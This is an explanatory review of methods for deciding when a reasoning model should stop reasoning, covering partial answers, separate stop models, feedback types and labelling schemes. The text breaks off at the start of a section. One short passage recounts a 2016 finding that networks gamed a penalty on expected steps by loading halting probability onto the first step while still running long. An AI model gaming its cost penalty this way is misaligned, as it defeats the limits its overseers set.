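# Learning when to stop reasoning: separate stop models, outcome scores and preferences over partial answers

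## Reasoning in steps, partial answers and the choice to stop

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it gives a short answer. These steps can run to thousands of words of calculation, revision and checking. Reasoning models answer hard mathematics and science questions better when they are allowed to reason for longer. But longer reasoning takes more time and costs more money, since whoever runs the model pays for every token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write), and much of the reasoning tends to come after the answer has stopped changing.

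By default, the model that writes the reasoning and the answer, called the *reasoner*, also decides when to stop. In a line of research that grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, a second, separately trained model makes this decision instead. This *stop model* reads the reasoning so far and decides whether to stop or continue.

### How a reasoner ends its own reasoning

A reasoner's output has two parts, the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning is text between two special tokens, and the answer follows the second, called the *end-of-reasoning marker*. The *trace* is the full reasoning the reasoner writes when uninterrupted, and a *prefix* is any opening stretch of a trace. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the trace is plain text the model has learned to put in a scratchpad, and that the surrounding software detects the special tokens and routes the scratchpad away from the user.

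At every position, the reasoner assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one. The end-of-reasoning marker is always one of these tokens, so stopping is just another token prediction. In a trace of 1,060 tokens, the software could have drawn the marker at any of the 1,060 positions but drew a different token each time. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that the marker was often among the ten most probable next tokens at the ends of sentences, but the reasoner continued with words such as "wait", "or" and "but" instead.

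Training sets those odds. Ronacher notes that in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, a short line in the hidden instructions sets reasoning effort to low, and the model has learned to respond to that line with a shorter trace. The marker also carries some information about the answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) compares two ways of stopping a trace after a trial answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Stopping when the reasoner produced the marker on its own gave higher accuracy than stopping when the trial answer had a high probability.

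Some software can switch reasoning off altogether by writing the end-of-reasoning marker itself, before the reasoner has produced any tokens. The reasoner then continues from a text in which the reasoning has already ended, and gives its answer.

### Partial answers

The same method works in the middle of a trace. The reasoner decodes a few tokens from a copy of the prefix, followed by the end-of-reasoning marker and a short cue such as "Final answer:". The result is a *partial answer*, the answer the reasoner gives if its reasoning ends at that point. The original trace is unchanged, so if the decision is to continue, the reasoner resumes at the next token. A *checkpoint* is any point where a stop decision is made.

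*Reasoning Theater* (2026) traces the technique to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, who wanted to know whether models rely on their written reasoning. It soon became a way to limit computation. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, budget forcing, that closes the reasoning in this way once it reaches a maximum length. The simplest stopping rule, a *static budget*, uses only this limit, ending the reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens.

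In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026), the reasoner decodes each early answer greedily, always taking the most probable token, and stops at the first line break after some text, at its end-of-sequence token, or after 48 tokens. It produces the final answer the same way at the end of the complete trace, so early and final answers differ only in how much reasoning came before them.

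One of their logged questions illustrates a run of partial answers. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? The ratio has 18 parts, so each part is 9 years, Allen is 99 now, and the answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced a reasoning trace of 1,060 tokens for this question.

| Reasoning tokens before the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
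|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

With no reasoning at all the reasoner gives 99, which is Allen's age today: the ratio comes out right and the last step is missing. More reasoning then produces two new wrong answers. The correct one appears at 512 tokens and stays. It is a *stable answer*, one that agrees with every later partial answer on the same trace, and the remaining 548 tokens only confirm it. (The true turning point lies somewhere between 384 and 512. Checkpoints find it only to the nearest gap.)

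A rule that stops at 512 or later returns 109, the correct answer. A rule that stops at 256 returns 112, so it gets wrong a question that full reasoning answers correctly. Dong and colleagues count such a question as *lost*. A question that full reasoning also gets wrong cannot be lost, however early the rule stops, so the count includes only errors caused by stopping early.

In this example, stopping as soon as the answer repeats gives the wrong answer. The first two partial answers agree, so a rule that requires two matching answers in a row stops at 128 tokens with 99. A rule that requires three in a row gets the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens. By then the model has also generated seven partial answers of four or five tokens each, and the total is eight or nine tokens fewer than full reasoning.

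Partial answers usually take little extra computation, provided the serving system stores its computation for the prefix and can branch from it. Dong and colleagues count 768 tokens, plus 28 for the six partial answers, when the system checks at every checkpoint and stops at 768. Without that storage, the operator must send the prefix again for each check and once more to resume, and pays for the input each time.

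### How early answers settle

The case for stopping early depends on how often other traces look like the second half of that one. Two measurements of different things, both from 2025, did much to establish this case.

Liu and Wang took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They split each trace into sentences, forced an answer after every sentence, and looked for the earliest sentence from which the answer never changed again. They report that on mathematics, models typically settle after about 60% of the reasoning steps. In their distributions, the most common settling point is near zero for NaturalQuestions, a set of factual look-ups, but around 80% of the trace for MATH-500 and the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. It is close to 90% for graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and the AIME 2024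 mathematics competition. A tail of questions that settle early could reconcile the 60% figure with the later peaks in mathematics, but the peaks are a better planning guide for an operator with hard questions. Larger models generally settled earlier than smaller ones.

That study used the reasoner's own final answer as the standard, whether or not it was correct, while Yang and colleagues used the answer key. In the exploratory test behind their stopping method, DEER, they let a 14-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek-distilled family finish its reasoning traces on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They split the traces at words that signal a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and kept the traces with more than five pieces. They then stopped the reasoning at various points, after 20% to 90% of the pieces. For about 75% of the samples, at least one early exit gave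 a correct answer, and for 36.7%, an exit in the first half of the trace did. The model solved some problems only when it was stopped early.

The 75% figure is the share of samples, in a very small test, for which at least one of several cuts succeeds. Identifying that cut requires the answer key, so the figure doesn't show whether any rule could find a good stopping point. In the same paper, with only 20% of the reasoning steps, 60.8% of the MATH-500 questions that the model had originally answered correctly stayed correct, as did 35.1% of those in GPQA. Cutting at that point therefore loses roughly two in five of the correct MATH-500 answers and nearly two in three of the correct GPQA answers.

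Newer and larger measurements support the basic pattern. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, forced an answer every 2,048 tokens on 3,551 traces of Qwen3.5-9B. Half of the traces had settled on their final answer within the first 36% of the reasoning. Tokens generated after the answer settled made up 54% of all reasoning tokens on the harder of the two question sets and 64% on the easier one. If anything, the wide spacing between checks makes these two shares too low. Wrong answers also settled early. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, 59% of the tokens came after that answer had formed. A stable answer is therefore much stronger evidence of what the model's final answer will be than of whether that answer is correct.

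How early an answer settles also depends on the kind of answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence on four kinds of task. For the small model Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changes in 32% of queries and that about 760 tokens follow the last change. The 32% is an average over very different tasks. The answer never changed in 98% of traces when the model had to pick a tool from a list, 59% on multiple-choice questions and 19% on problems with a numeric answer. Numeric answers changed about seven times per trace, and most of these changes reversed within a few sentences. A question with four options gives the model few answers to switch between, so traces in free-form mathematics may differ considerably from those used to tune a stopping rule on multiple choice.

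An answer can take several reasoning steps to form and still form well before the end of the trace, as the answer 109 did. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test that branched off after each step and asked for the answer. Of the trials that ended correctly, fewer than 5% had the correct answer after the first step, and accuracy with the question alone was 1.5%, so the correct answer built up gradually. This conflicts only with the strong claim that the reasoner has its answer from the start and the trace contributes nothing to it.

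### Two ways to stop badly

*Overthinking* is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Liu and Wang give an example from GSM8K about a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses. The model divides to get 12 years, checks the result, finds no error and answers 12, after 439 tokens. The check was even less useful than Liu and Wang suggest, because it missed a mistake. The question asks when the owner starts earning money, and after 12 years he has only recovered his $90, so the answer should be 13. In other traces, the extra reasoning replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

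The opposite error is stopping too soon, and it can happen even very late in a trace. On the harder set of 1,276 problems, Lorup first capped the reasoning at about 32,000 tokens, and 213 traces hit the cap. Letting those traces continue to as many as 80,000 tokens raised the number of problems solved by 32.

Overthinking mostly wastes tokens, while stopping too soon loses the correct answer, and no fact about the reasoner determines how many tokens a correct answer is worth. A rule that stops earlier will overthink less but stop too soon more often, unless it can distinguish settled answers from provisional ones. This is hard to do partway through a trace. In the ages example, 99 followed by 99 looks as settled as 109 followed by 109. Lorup states explicitly that finding the point where an answer settles takes hindsight. That point is easy to mark once the trace is complete, but a stop model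 has to estimate it from the prefix.

### Learned halting before reasoning models

Networks that learn when to stop are older than reasoning models. The early ones, from 2016 to 2021, were small, and each step updated an internal list of numbers instead of producing text. But they had several of the same problems as reasoning models.

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit to a network that processes its input in repeated steps. After each step the unit emits a number between 0 and 1, and the network halts once these numbers add up to almost 1. Its output is an average over all the steps, weighted by the same numbers. Left to itself such a network would ponder for as long as it could, so Graves added a charge to the training loss:

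total loss = prediction loss + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost tracks the number of steps, and τ sets how heavily each step is penalized. On one test, the network had to decide whether a list of 64 entries held an odd number of ones. Without adaptive computation time, it got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With it, and with τ at 0.03 or below, the error rate fell below 5%. The network's behavior depended heavily on τ, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose a good value.

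A footnote in the same paper describes an early case of a network exploiting its length penalty. In a variant that penalized the *expected* number of steps, networks learned to keep the penalty low while still running for many steps. They put almost all the halting probability on the first step, then made the outputs of the late steps so large that these dominated the average despite their tiny weights.

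Shen, Huang and colleagues (2016) built *ReasoNet* for reading comprehension. The network passes over a document several times, and after each pass a *termination gate* randomly decides whether to stop and answer, with a probability that depends on the network's current state. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and intermediate passes receive no reward. Ordinary training cannot pass corrections back through a random yes-or-no decision, so they used reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to reward more probable. They also compared each reward with the average for the same question over all possible stopping points, so that a stop did not get credit just because the question was easy. They did not penalize extra passes, but they set a maximum number (five in their news-article experiments).

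Five years later Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, cleaned up the probabilities. At step *n* their network gives λₙ, the chance of halting now given that it has not halted before. The chance that it halts at exactly step *n* is then

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

PonderNet takes its answer from the step at which the network halts, whereas Graves's Adaptive Computation Time blends the outputs of all the steps. Training weights the error at each step by pₙ, the probability of halting at that step. Instead of penalizing each step, PonderNet penalizes departures from a preset distribution of halting times, which an engineer can read as an expected number of steps. On the odd-or-even test, when trained on short inputs and tested on longer ones, PonderNet was almost perfect, while Adaptive Computation Time stayed at chance.

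In all three designs, the part that halts and the part that answers belong to one network and are trained together. A stop model, by contrast, is added to a reasoner that already exists and whose weights usually stay fixed. In 2022, Creswell and Shanahan introduced the *halter*, a language model that decides when another language model has reasoned enough.

### Outcome feedback and preference feedback

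A stop model needs some signal of which stops were good. *Outcome feedback* scores only the final result, while process feedback scores each step. To score a stop by its outcome, we close the trace at the checkpoint, compare the partial answer with the answer key and, if tokens matter, subtract a penalty for the number used. The result is an *outcome score*. In the ages example, a stop at 512 earns credit for a correct answer and a stop at 256 does not. Nobody has to read the reasoning to assign these scores, but they can miss wrong steps behind a correct answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K. A model that learned only from final-answer correctness and one that learned to imitate human-written solutions had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. However, 19.8%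 of the first model's correct answers involved at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's, though human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

*Preference feedback* needs no answer key. A judge sees two items and marks one as better, and a model learns to give the better items higher scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. People picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. The scoring model, or reward model, turns two scores r(A) and r(B) into a predicted choice:

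P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For stopping, a *preference pair* consists of two partial answers or continuations of the reasoning, plus the judge's choice between them. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. If the partial answer is 119 after 384 tokens and 109 after 512, a preference pair can record that the second is better, but not whether either is correct or whether the extra 128 tokens were worth using.

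## What a separate stop model reads and how it decides

Whichever kind of feedback trains it, a stop model works inside the same short loop. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, split this loop into four parts. A checkpoint function picks the moments at which to consider stopping. The stop model turns the question and the current prefix into a score. A stopping rule turns the score into a decision, and if the decision is to stop, the software closes the reasoning and the reasoner answers. The simplest rule is a threshold τ:

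stop at the first checkpoint where score(question, prefix) ≥ τ

When the score is below the threshold, the reasoner continues exactly as it would without a stop model. Nguyen and colleagues use this to test many methods with little compute. They record one full trace per question and replay it to every method, showing each only the prefix. In the same tests, some reasoners kept deriving and checking in the space meant for the answer, even after their reasoning had been closed.

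A stop model can correct a wrong decision to continue at the next checkpoint, but it cannot undo a wrong decision to stop, so the risk of stopping too early grows with the number of decisions. In the ages example, the correct answer had appeared by token 512. A stop model that scored every token and wrongly decided to stop at one in a hundred would make about five such errors before that point, and the first would end the reasoning. A design that checks so frequently needs some protection against single errors.

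### The halter

The first language model used to stop another one worked on much shorter reasoning. It was part of a system in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) that answers questions from a supplied list of statements. In each cycle, a selection model picks a few statements relevant to the question, and an inference model that sees only those statements writes one conclusion. The system then adds that conclusion to the list.

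One of their questions is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system first combines two statements about runways and concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. It then adds a statement that more pathways mean less congestion, and concludes that more runways reduce congestion. Only the second conclusion settles the question. Neither the selection model nor the inference model can distinguish the two, so the system needs a third model, the *halter*, to do so.

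The halter, the model that decides when to stop, is a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. After each inference, the system gives it the question and the newest inference, followed by "Do you know the answer?", and it replies "Yes" or "No". If it replies "No", the system makes another inference. If it replies "Yes", the halter gets a second prompt with the inference and the answer options, and picks the option that best matches the inference. If the halter doesn't reply "Yes" within a preset number of steps, the system returns "Unknown".

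Creswell and Shanahan made the training examples from two collections of worked proofs, EntailmentBank (grade-school science) and ProofWriter (logic puzzles about whether a statement is true). In the science proofs, each intermediate step became an example with the target "No", and the last step one with the target "Yes". Each proof also gave one example of choosing the answer. For the logic puzzles, they trained a second halter that decides whether to stop and chooses the answer in one prompt, with "Unknown" as the target for intermediate steps and "True" or "False" for the last. They trained each component separately and never tuned the whole system for correct final answers.

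The halter is given so little text because a 7-billion-parameter model can already answer some school science questions from memory. If its prompt included the question, the options and the whole chain of reasoning, it could pick an option that way and ignore the reasoning. The second prompt leaves out the question, so the choice has to rest on the final inference. Creswell and Shanahan tested this by swapping the list of statements for one from an unrelated problem. A system that reasons from the statements should then fail. Theirs still answered 9.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for a baseline model that wrote a proof and an answer in one go.

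The drawback of this protection is that everything the answer depends on must fit into a single sentence. This works for a proof whose last line states the conclusion, but modern reasoning models spread their intermediate results over thousands of tokens, and the latest sentence may contain none of them (for example, "Let me check that again").

Given the correct proofs from the EntailmentBank test set, the halter reached 88.8% accuracy, and its ProofWriter counterpart was almost perfect. With the system's own inferences, accuracy on EntailmentBank fell to 72.4%, or 55.9% when the list also contained irrelevant statements. A separate value function that ranks competing steps raised both figures. Excluding the questions that ended in "Unknown" raised accuracy to 87.5% and 83.7% on the two versions of the task, so the halter mostly answered "Unknown" on questions the system would have got wrong.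 Few later stop models have an equivalent of "Unknown". If they never signal a stop, the reasoner finishes its trace and answers.

### Stop models that read text

The verifier in *FlashThink* (2025) is the modern method most similar to the halter. It is an off-the-shelf language model from the Qwen, Llama or Mistral family. Given the question and the reasoning so far, it answers yes or no to whether the reasoning is sufficient to support solving the question. Unlike the halter, it needs only a prompt, not a training set. Each decision requires only one word of output, but because the verifier is a different model from the reasoner, it can't reuse the reasoner's stored computation and has to process the text itself.

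Unlike the halter, this verifier sees the question and the full reasoning together. It can reply "yes" because the question is easy for it, even if the reasoner, which has to give the answer, hasn't worked it out yet.

Looking for repetition in the text takes less compute. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes PUMA, which splits the decision between a small trained model and the reasoner. The small model is an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It flags a reasoning step that seems to add nothing to the recent ones. PUMA prompts the reasoner for a partial answer only after a step is flagged, and it stops if that answer is stable and the reasoner gives it a high enough probability. A fallback ends the reasoning if the trace is well advanced, no partial answer has passed the test and the reasoner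 keeps producing redundant steps.

The second stage is necessary because repetition alone doesn't show whether a check will find a mistake. Checks that find one and checks that find nothing both start by repeating an earlier calculation.

### Stop models that read partial answers

Partial answers give a stop model something more definite to go on. The learned rule of Dong and colleagues, LearnStop, is about as small as such a model can be. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It has eight inputs:

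- the number of reasoning tokens so far (as a logarithm) and the index of the checkpoint
- the average log-probability and the average entropy of the partial answer's tokens, where entropy measures how widely the reasoner spreads its probability over alternatives
- whether the answer repeats the previous one, how many times in a row it has appeared, and what share of all partial answers so far agree with it
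- how often words such as "wait" appear in the reasoning

The output is the estimated probability that stopping now is safe, meaning that it would not make the question a lost one. Dong and colleagues trained a separate rule for each reasoner and task, using 500 questions with known answers (348 for GPQA-Diamond).

In the ages example, the inputs that measure agreement favor the wrong answer. When 99 repeats at 128 tokens, all the partial answers so far are 99, but when 109 repeats at 768 tokens, only two of the six are 109. The classifier has to rely on its other inputs, such as the number of tokens, to learn that two matching answers are weak evidence near the start of a trace.

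If the serving system can branch from its stored computation, asking for a partial answer at every checkpoint adds between 0.8% and 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. If it can't, the operator has to resend the prefix each time, and these prefixes quickly dominate the cost. In the ages example, stopping at 768 tokens means resending 3,328 tokens, not counting the question, in addition to the 796 that the reasoner generates. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, the resent tokens cost as much as 832 output tokens. The total is then equivalent to 1,628 output tokens, compared with 1,065 for letting the reasoner finish.

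Nguyen and colleagues found that answers to programming questions averaged around 600 tokens and tended to open with the same standard lines of code, so a short partial answer reveals almost nothing. They excluded methods that compare partial answers in full from their main coding tests because of the compute required.

Dong and colleagues set LearnStop's threshold so that it would lose at most 5% of all questions. With Qwen3-32B, LearnStop saved 50.6% of the tokens on GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, it saved 19.2% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.6%.

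### Stop models that read hidden states

At every token, each layer of a reasoner computes a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and the last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. A stop model can read these numbers without making the reasoner generate extra text, but it needs access to the reasoner's internals, so it can't be used with reasoners available only through a provider's interface.

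The simplest stop model is the gate that Datta and colleagues tested. It takes the hidden state of the last token in a reasoning step, applies one learned weight to each number and produces a score between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues built a similar rule, HiddenStop, which applies a logistic regression to a compressed hidden state at each checkpoint. It prompts the model for a partial answer only once, when it stops the reasoning. Both rules base each decision on the hidden state at a single point, although that state already reflects much of the earlier text.

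Liu and Wang's stop model, Learn-to-Stop, is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. After each sentence of reasoning, it reads the reasoner's final-layer hidden state, updates its memory and gives the probability that the reasoning should stop. It has one layer of 128 units, or a few million weights when the reasoner has billions. Its training labels come from the reasoner's partial answers, so training needs no answer key. The results below are for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

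| | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 800 | 800 | 320 | 78 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy with full reasoning | 41.6% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy with Learn-to-Stop | 43.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% | 24.2% |
| Tokens saved | 48.0% | 44.5% | 31.6% | 39.2% |

The last two columns use 100 test questions each, so the drop on MATH-500 is a difference of five questions. QwQ-32B was also a favorable case. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the LSTM saved 10.4% of the tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy fell from 79% to 74%. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 3.0%.

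Liu and Wang also checked by hand where the LSTM stopped on GPQA-Diamond questions that a distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly with full reasoning. It stopped later than necessary on 63.6% of them and at the right moment on 18.2%. On 3%, the answer was correct but the shortened reasoning didn't support it. On the remaining 15% or so, it stopped too soon and gave a wrong answer. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 33 traces, with 21 late stops and five wrong answers. Raising the threshold would presumably have prevented some of the wrong answers but made the late stops even later.

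The most elaborate of these designs makes a prediction at every token. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) copy the last layer of the reasoner, add a small output unit and train the result to predict whether the reasoner's final answer has already appeared in the trace. The copied layer reads the final-layer hidden states of all the tokens so far. Reasoning ends when the predicted probability exceeds 0.7 for at least six of the last ten tokens.

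The vote guards against single false alarms and adds little delay. On MATH-500, the typical stop came six or seven tokens after the answer first appeared, close to the minimum of six that the vote imposes. The size of the window made hardly any difference, because the predicted probability tends to jump once and stay high. Access to the earlier tokens mattered more. When Nagle and colleagues replaced the copied layer with a simpler network that reads one hidden state at a time, the score on their validation set fell by 10% to 17%. This is a reason to doubt gates that read a single state, at least for finding the exact token at which an answer arrives.

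Nagle and colleagues trained their stop model on far more data than the LSTM used. For each reasoner, they sampled about 110,800 traces on mathematics, programming and science questions. Another language model searched each trace for the place where the final answer first appeared, and found it in roughly three quarters of them. The traces it failed on were longer, with a median of 5,691 tokens compared with 3,037 for the rest, so the training set has fewer of the hard cases. Generating and labeling the traces took about 1,416 GPU-hours per reasoner.

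Running the extra layer slows the generation of each token by 10.8% for Qwen3-8B and 7.5% for Qwen3-14B. The shorter traces saved more time than the layer added. On a sample of MATH-500 questions, the average response time of Qwen3-8B fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. At that rate, a machine that handles one question at a time would have to answer about 274,000 questions to save the 1,416 hours spent on data preparation. A server that handles many at once would have to answer more.

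Nguyen and colleagues describe reading hidden states as adding relatively little overhead and generating partial answers as adding a lot. The reverse can be true when answers are short and the system can branch from stored computation. LearnStop's partial answers add at most 7.2% to the tokens, about the same percentage as TERMINATOR's smallest slowdown. These figures measure tokens and speed respectively, but they are close enough to show that neither method always has the lower overhead. For code, generating partial answers still adds more overhead than reading hidden states.

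With Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR cut the reasoning to 45% of its original length on MATH-500, 70% on HumanEval's programming problems, 71% on AIME 2025 and 86% on GPQA. Nagle and colleagues compared it with several other methods on these four test sets, using four reasoners. In 14 of the 16 combinations, no other method gave both shorter reasoning and higher accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues later retrained TERMINATOR for other reasoners and found much larger accuracy losses.

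In the original study, the predicted probability often rises gradually on hard questions from AIME 2025 and GPQA, without a clear jump. In 34% of the AIME traces, the answer appeared only in the last fifth of the trace, and the typical stop in this group came before the answer.

### Predicting success before the trace ends

Stop models of this kind rely on hidden states containing information about how the reasoning is going. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea that hidden states can be used to predict, before a solution is complete, whether it will be correct. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two ordinary language models prompted to work step by step, with solutions of at most 512 tokens. For each model and each of three sets of mathematics questions, they trained a small network on the hidden states from 10,000 solutions. Half the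 solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

The network predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy before the model had written any tokens. Afzal and colleagues compared it with BERT, a text classifier that takes only the words as input. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, whose test answers were graded by human annotators.

| Accuracy in predicting success | AQuA | Olympiad | cn-k12 |
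|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, before the solution starts | 53.5% | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Hidden states, before the solution starts | 60.0% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Text only, complete solution | 50.6% | 66.9% | 62.4% |
| Hidden states, complete solution | 69.4% | 75.9% | 70.9% |

The hidden states contain information that BERT could not find in the text. But BERT scored 69.1% on the Olympiad problems from the question alone, so success is probably predictable in large part from how hard the question looks. The signal was weakest on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with answer options. Predictions from the hidden states scored 60.0% there at the start and 51.5%, barely better than guessing, after a tenth of the solution.

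Reading the text can also work better than reading the hidden states. On AQuA with Mistral-7B, BERT did better than the hidden states from 60% to 90% of the way through the solution. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong solutions often included a statement that none of the options matched, which is easy to detect from the text.

The row for Olympiad problems may matter most for stopping. There, the prediction was as accurate before the first token as after the last one. Such a score could help decide which questions should get more computation, but it is little help in deciding *when* to stop, because its accuracy hardly changes as the reasoning proceeds. Predicting that the reasoning will reach the answer is not enough for a stop model, which has to detect when it has done so.

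Afzal and colleagues also tried interrupting Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Olympiad problems with an instruction to stop computing and give the answer in two or three words. Halfway through the solution, its answer matched its eventual answer on 28 problems. With 99% of the solution written, the answers matched on only 57. So little reasoning was missing at that point that the instruction itself must have caused many of the mismatches. Even a perfectly timed stop doesn't help if the reasoner can't answer properly when interrupted.

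### The case for and against a separate model

A separate stop model leaves the reasoner unchanged, so an operator can switch the stop model off for an important question and get the original behavior back. Training the reasoner to write less changes every trace it produces, including those on questions where the extra length was useful.

The same property limits how much a stop model can save, because the model can only choose where to stop the trace that the reasoner writes. If the answer settles 90% of the way through, as it most often did on GPQA-Diamond in Liu and Wang's measurements, even perfect timing saves only a tenth of the reasoning. A reasoner that learned to reason more directly could save more.

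Another advantage is that an operator can adjust the threshold without retraining. Nagle and colleagues lowered TERMINATOR's threshold from 0.9 to 0.1, which improved the compression rate on GPQA by 27% but reduced accuracy by 4%. An operator can also use questions with known answers to choose a threshold that keeps the share of lost questions below a set limit.

Raising the probability of the reasoner's own end-of-reasoning marker takes less effort than training a stop model. Liu and Wang tried this with a fixed rule. On MATH-500, the same setting made QwQ-32B's traces 2% longer, but halved those of the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and lowered its accuracy from 91% to 68%. With the LSTM, the two reasoners' accuracies were 93% and 90%, respectively. This is good evidence that a trained stop model works better than that particular adjustment. However, the LSTM also needed different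 settings for different tasks. Its thresholds ranged from 0.50 to 0.99, so a score of 0.9 would stop the reasoning on one kind of question and not on another.

Using a separate stop model also makes the decision easier to inspect. The software can log a score at every checkpoint, and an engineer can see what the reasoner had just written when the score rose. In LearnStop, the eight weights also show exactly how much each input contributed to a stop. TERMINATOR's score comes from a full network layer, so the log doesn't show why the score changed.

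However, a separate stop model is another model for the operator to train, run and maintain. Nagle and colleagues had to write their own version of TERMINATOR for a standard serving engine. The stop model's dependence on one reasoner is probably a larger burden. Hidden states differ so much between model families that Nagle and colleagues don't expect a trained TERMINATOR to work on another family without further training. Anyone who replaces the reasoner therefore has to collect new traces, label them and train again.

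Stop models that read text are easier to transfer to a new reasoner. For their tests on five reasoners, Nguyen and colleagues retrained TERMINATOR but used PUMA's original redundancy detector. LearnStop falls in between. Its inputs are available for any reasoner that exposes its text and token probabilities, but its weights reflect how confident a particular reasoner tends to be and how early its answers stop changing. Refitting them takes a few hundred questions with known answers.

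## Labelling stop points by the answers they lead to

To train or refit a stop model, a developer needs recorded traces with every checkpoint labelled stop or continue. These labels usually come from partial answers. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoner, write 1,000 traces on 50 mathematics problems. They placed up to 40 checkpoints in each trace, at paragraph breaks and before phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me". At each checkpoint they took a partial answer of up to 16 tokens, and software checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to a reference answer. Generating the partial answers took about 32 minutes.

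Because the whole trace exists before training starts, researchers can label each possible stop point using what comes later in the trace. They have defined a good stop in several ways, and the definition affects what the stop model learns.

### Five definitions of a good stop

Call the partial answer at checkpoint *j* aⱼ, and the partial answer at the end of the trace a_end.

- The *correctness label* is stop if aⱼ matches the answer key. It ignores everything after checkpoint *j*.
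- The *match label* is stop if aⱼ equals a_end, whether or not a_end is correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, call such a checkpoint a safe stop, and they look for the earliest one in each trace.
- The *stability label*, which Liu and Wang used to train their LSTM, is stop if aⱼ and every later partial answer equal a_end.
- The *arrival label*, which Nagle and colleagues used for TERMINATOR, is stop at every token from the point where the text of the trace first derives the final answer. It doesn't use partial answers.
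- The *no-loss label* of Dong and colleagues is continue only if stopping would lose the question, meaning that full reasoning ends correctly and aⱼ is wrong. Otherwise it is stop.

Brown and colleagues write the stability label as a product over the remaining checkpoints, up to the last one, *K*:

yⱼ = E(aⱼ, a_end) × E(aⱼ₊₁, a_end) × … × E(a_K, a_end)

E is 1 if two answers are equivalent and 0 otherwise, so one later answer that disagrees makes the product 0. A program can label a whole trace in one backward pass from the last checkpoint.

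The definitions hardly differ in the ages example. The partial answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, and the trace ended with 109, which is correct. All four labels that use partial answers are "continue" at the first four checkpoints and "stop" at the last three. The arrival label changes to "stop" where the trace first reaches 109, probably between tokens 384 and 512.

The definitions are easier to tell apart on a trace from Brown and colleagues, in which Qwen3-4B answers a question about a pie chart. The correct answer is 107 degrees. The model's partial answer was 107 at token 1,235, then changed to 106, and was 107 again from token 1,573 to the end. In the table below, the arrival row assumes that the model had derived 107 in its text by token 1,235. The last two columns describe an imagined trace whose partial answers are all wrong.

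| Label | 107 at token 1,235 | 106, in between | 107 from token 1,573 | Wrong trace, before its final answer appears | Wrong trace, after its answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | stop | continue | stop | continue | continue |
| Match | stop | continue | stop | continue | stop |
| Stability | continue | continue | stop | continue | stop |
| Arrival | stop | stop | stop | continue | stop |
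| No-loss | stop | continue | stop | stop | stop |

### What the labels reward

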